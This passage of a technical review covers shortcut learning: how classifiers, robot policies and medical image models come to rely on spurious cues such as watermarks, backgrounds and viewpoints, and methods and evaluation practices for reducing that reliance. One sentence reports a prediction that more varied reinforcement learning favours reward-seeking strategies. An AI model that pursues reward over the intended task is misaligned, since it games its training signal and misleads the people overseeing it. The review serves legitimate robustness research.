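Li and colleagues' own method, *Last Layer Ensemble*, edits the training images in a different way for each known cue, here by swapping backgrounds or objects between classes. It then trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image, on top of shared features. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a test image resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. The method needs no cue labels on individual images, but someone has to list the cues and know how to edit them.

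### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many ImageNet training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. No carton image in the validation set has one. They built *ImageNet-W* by adding a similar transparent watermark to every validation image. The overall accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

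CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons without training on ImageNet. One of its training collections also contains watermarked cartons, so using a much larger dataset didn't remove the cue.

The researchers then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images edited to disrupt one cue at a time. All figures are in points.

| Images edited to disrupt | Drop with watermark | Carton gain with watermark | Drop with altered textures | Drop with mismatched backgrounds |
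|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Changing textures can make the watermark stand out more, which may explain why the carton gain rose. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points represents just three images. Most of the other increases are fractions of a point. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that reducing a model's reliance on one cue increases its reliance on another.

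### When a wider gap doesn't mean more reliance

Li and colleagues describe these results as one remedy amplifying another shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that a gap can widen even if the model relies on the other cue exactly as much as before. In a simple linear model, each cue has a strength $s$, and the model classifies an example correctly when

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{mislead}} s_j > 0.$$

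The sums cover only the shortcuts that remain after training on edited images. Suppose the core feature has strength 2, the background 4 and the object 3. The totals are then:

| Test images | Neither cue removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the background misleads | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the object misleads | 3 | −1 | 2 |
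| Both mislead | −5 | −1 | 2 |

Removing the background makes the model fail when only the object misleads, even though the object's strength is still 3, because the background had been outweighing the object on those images. The lowest total still rises at each step, and Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as more cues are removed. Some shortcuts can remain, as long as the core feature outweighs their combined strength.

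Much of the UrbanCars data fits this account. One method uses only the object labels and discards images until the groups are balanced. Accuracy fell from 82% to 33% on images where only the background was misleading, and rose from 29% to 31% where both cues were. It looks as if the network lost the help of the object cue, which had pointed to the right answer when only the background was misleading. The CutMix result doesn't fit, because accuracy with both cues misleading fell from 28% to 10%. CutMix must have made the network rely more on the background or less on the car.

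Alavi also tested the rule on deep networks. Photographs of cats and dogs contained four planted cues, each of which indicated the correct label 95% of the time. When removing another cue changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount, the change was in the predicted direction 97.6% of the time. Removing all four cues raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%. With eight cues, removing only four lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on images where some of the remaining four were misleading. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

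A single worst-group score can reflect real progress but miss new errors elsewhere. The method proposed in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reaches 71.6% in the worst group on UrbanCars, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training, but the comparison doesn't separate errors by cue. In Alavi's rerun, JTT closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

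### Perturbations aimed at the cue

Editing an image works only if the edit doesn't change the core feature. Alavi tested this by sometimes pasting in a bird of the other class while keeping the original label. When training removed only the background cue, bad edits at a rate of 5% cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Random label flips at the same rate should do less damage, because after a flip neither the bird nor the watermark matches the label. After a bad edit the watermark still matches, so it becomes a better predictor than the bird.

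Pal and colleagues avoid editing images by adding noise to a network's internal features. Their method, SITAR, uses an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. Extra pressure during training encourages each number to represent a separate property. For each number $z_j$, the program calculates its correlation with the task label $y$ and adds noise in proportion:

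$$v_j = |\operatorname{corr}(\mu_j,y)|, \qquad \bar z_j = z_j + \alpha v_j e_j.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the encoder's average value for $z_j$, $e_j$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ sets the overall amount of noise. The classifier $f$ must predict the label from the noisy numbers, and a further term, $\lambda\lVert f(z)-f(\bar z)\rVert^2$, penalises any change in its output caused by the noise. For small noise, this term penalises the classifier's sensitivity to each number in proportion to $v_j^2$, so a number with correlation 0.8 gets 16 times the penalty of one with correlation 0.2.

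They tested this on Colored MNIST, where a network that uses only the digit's shape can reach about 75% accuracy. In the shifted test, colour usually or always indicated the wrong label, except in the first row, where it carried no information about the label.

| Colour right in training | Ordinary, same conditions | Ordinary, shifted | JTT, shifted | SITAR, same conditions | SITAR, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
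| 50% | 74.4 | 73.8 | 56.3 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| 70% | 73.8 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| 90% | 83.2 | 27.3 | 61.2 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 70.3 |

SITAR worked even when the shortcut was deterministic. Adding equal noise to every number failed, and so did adding targeted noise without penalizing changes in output.

The method assumes that the numbers most correlated with the label encode the shortcut. This holds for Colored MNIST, where one number encodes colour and has a correlation of 0.72 with the label, while the digit's shape is spread over several numbers. But the calculation doesn't distinguish shortcuts from core features. If a single number encoded the core feature and the shortcut were spread over several, SITAR would penalise the core feature most.

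The method did much worse on Waterbirds without minority examples, where worst-group accuracy was 31.0%, against 23.9% for ordinary training. Pal and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder couldn't separate out a background that fills so much of the image. They got 87.3% with a pretrained network, but the training set then included minority examples, so that result doesn't show how well the method works without them.

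A small number of cue labels can replace the assumption about correlation. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues split a trained network's features into a larger set, most of which are inactive for any one image, and switched off the 1% that correlated most with the known cue. With 25 labelled images from each of the four Waterbirds groups, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 83.3% without retraining the network. AlexNet, an older network, reached only 41.2%, compared with 58.4% when the researchers retrained its last layer.

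In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on human annotations to predict a mask of the image regions that matter for a robot's task. The network uses the camera image and the instruction. While the robot policy is fine-tuned, an extra loss pulls its attention towards those regions. The method doesn't blank any pixels, and the finished policy runs without the mask.

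Sun and colleagues tested four policies on eight simulated tasks, adding three to five irrelevant objects to the table. For one policy, π0.5, average success with these distractors rose from 41% to 71%. On five real tasks, it rose from 27% to 53%. In the real test closest to a misleading cue, a cabinet door that was always closed in training was open, and success rose from 23% to 53%. The masks can't remove a shortcut inside a relevant region, such as the colour of the object to pick up.

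| Remedy | What someone has to supply | What it assumes about the spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Edited images | A list of cues and a way to change each | Changing it leaves the core feature intact |
| Targeted noise (SITAR) | Task labels | It dominates the features most correlated with the label |
| Switching off features (Ahsan and colleagues) | Cue labels for a few images | The network's features for it can be separated from the core feature |
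| Region masks | Human annotations of relevant regions | It lies outside those regions |

### More varied training data

Developers can also collect data in which a cue no longer predicts the answer, instead of perturbing the cue. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to have its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so a policy can often infer the task from the scene. In a simulator, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel but reached for a coke can. The spoon and coke can tasks came from different sub-datasets.

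Xing and colleagues describe the problem with a formula for two equally large sub-datasets that share neither tasks nor viewpoints. Let $C$ be the sum of the entropies of task and viewpoint within each sub-dataset. The normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

With one task and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset, $C = 0$ and $\bar I = 1$, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, $C = 8$ and $\bar I = 0.33$. The viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset, but the recording could show any of that sub-dataset's four tasks. Only overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the remaining link between viewpoint and task.

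Their simulated experiments supported this. Policies relied less on the viewpoint when each sub-dataset was more varied or the two sub-datasets were more alike. But when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own viewpoint, the policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

They then fine-tuned π0, an earlier policy in the same series as π0.5, on a real robot with two cameras. At first, each viewpoint appeared with only one object and instruction. The table gives success on the swapped combinations and a human rating of how strongly the policy followed the viewpoint, both from 0 to 1.

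| Training data | Reliance on viewpoint | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object, seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object helped even though the original two still appeared from only one viewpoint each. The policy may have learned to follow instructions with either camera view, although part of the gain could come from the extra recordings.

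Variety could also favour a different shortcut. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied reinforcement learning favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis.

### A teacher trained without the shortcut

Medical researchers often can't collect a large dataset without shortcuts, but they may be able to check a small part of one. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher network on a clean 20% of their images. They added a shortcut cue to the rest and trained a student network on them. Small classifiers attached to the layers of both networks predicted the diagnosis, and the student's loss penalised differences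 between its classifiers' predictions and the teacher's.

The teacher's targets vary with the patient's image, unlike those in label smoothing, so a student that uses only the cue can't match them.

In one test, a small square in a fixed position perfectly predicted a collapsed lung in the training X-rays. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

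| Training | Square equally common in both classes | No square | X-rays from another institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all images clean | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| Ordinary, with the square | 0.533 | 0.599 | 0.548 |
| CutMix, with the square | 0.680 | 0.743 | 0.692 |
| Teacher and student | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.759 |

The student almost matched a network trained entirely on clean images, and did slightly better on X-rays from another institution. Matching the teacher only at the final output was much less effective, with an AUC of 0.640 in the first test. The method also did better than JTT and Group DRO when the images contained two planted cues, one for each class.

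Someone has to know that the teacher's images are free of the cue, even if nobody has to name it. The comparison with methods such as JTT favours the student, because the teacher gives it access to clean data that those methods aren't designed to use. Anyone with a clean subset should check that the student is better than the teacher.

### How to test a remedy fairly

Researchers should choose settings without looking at the shifted test conditions. Li and colleagues decided when to stop each UrbanCars run by worst-group accuracy on a balanced validation set, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't have. The stopping point matters a lot for methods such as JTT, where one extra training pass changed which cue caused more errors. Alavi instead used the last training pass and the same optimiser for every method. Researchers could also tune a method on one planted cue and test it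 on a different one.

Tests should also vary how reliable the cue is in training. At 90% reliability on Colored MNIST, JTT looked like a good remedy, with 61% accuracy in the shifted test. At 100%, it scored zero because the training data had no exceptions for it to find. A run at 50%, where there is no shortcut, shows how much the remedy harms performance when it isn't needed.

Testing only on images without the cue can hide how much a network relies on it. When Boland and colleagues planted a square in random positions, the ordinarily trained network had an AUC of 0.704 on images without the square, not far below the 0.754 of a network trained on clean images. On images where the square was equally common in both classes, its AUC fell to 0.554. The network had learned something about the disease but relied on the square when it was present. A fair test should therefore include images where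 the cue agrees with the label, is absent, and is reversed. Reversed cues alone are not enough, because a network could score well on them by learning to predict the opposite of what the cue suggests. With several cues, each combination should be scored separately.

Finally, a remedy needs to beat plain regularisation and an untargeted version of itself. Boland and colleagues tried training the student without a teacher, penalising confident predictions in its intermediate layers instead. In the fixed-square test, ordinary training detected every sick patient when the square agreed with the diagnosis and none when it didn't, a gap of 100 points. The confidence penalty reduced that gap to 11 points and the teacher reduced it to 8. The teacher had a clearer advantage in AUC, with 0.747 against 0.677. Without the confidence penalty for comparison, nearly all of the reduction in bias would have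 seemed to be due to the teacher.

The UrbanCars comparison by Li and colleagues didn't include random label flips or modality dropout. A comparison of fresh label flips with label smoothing should include stronger weight decay and vary the shortcut cue's reliability. For modality dropout, researchers could add a shortcut cue to one input stream and compare targeted with random dropping under three conditions, with that stream working, missing or misleading.
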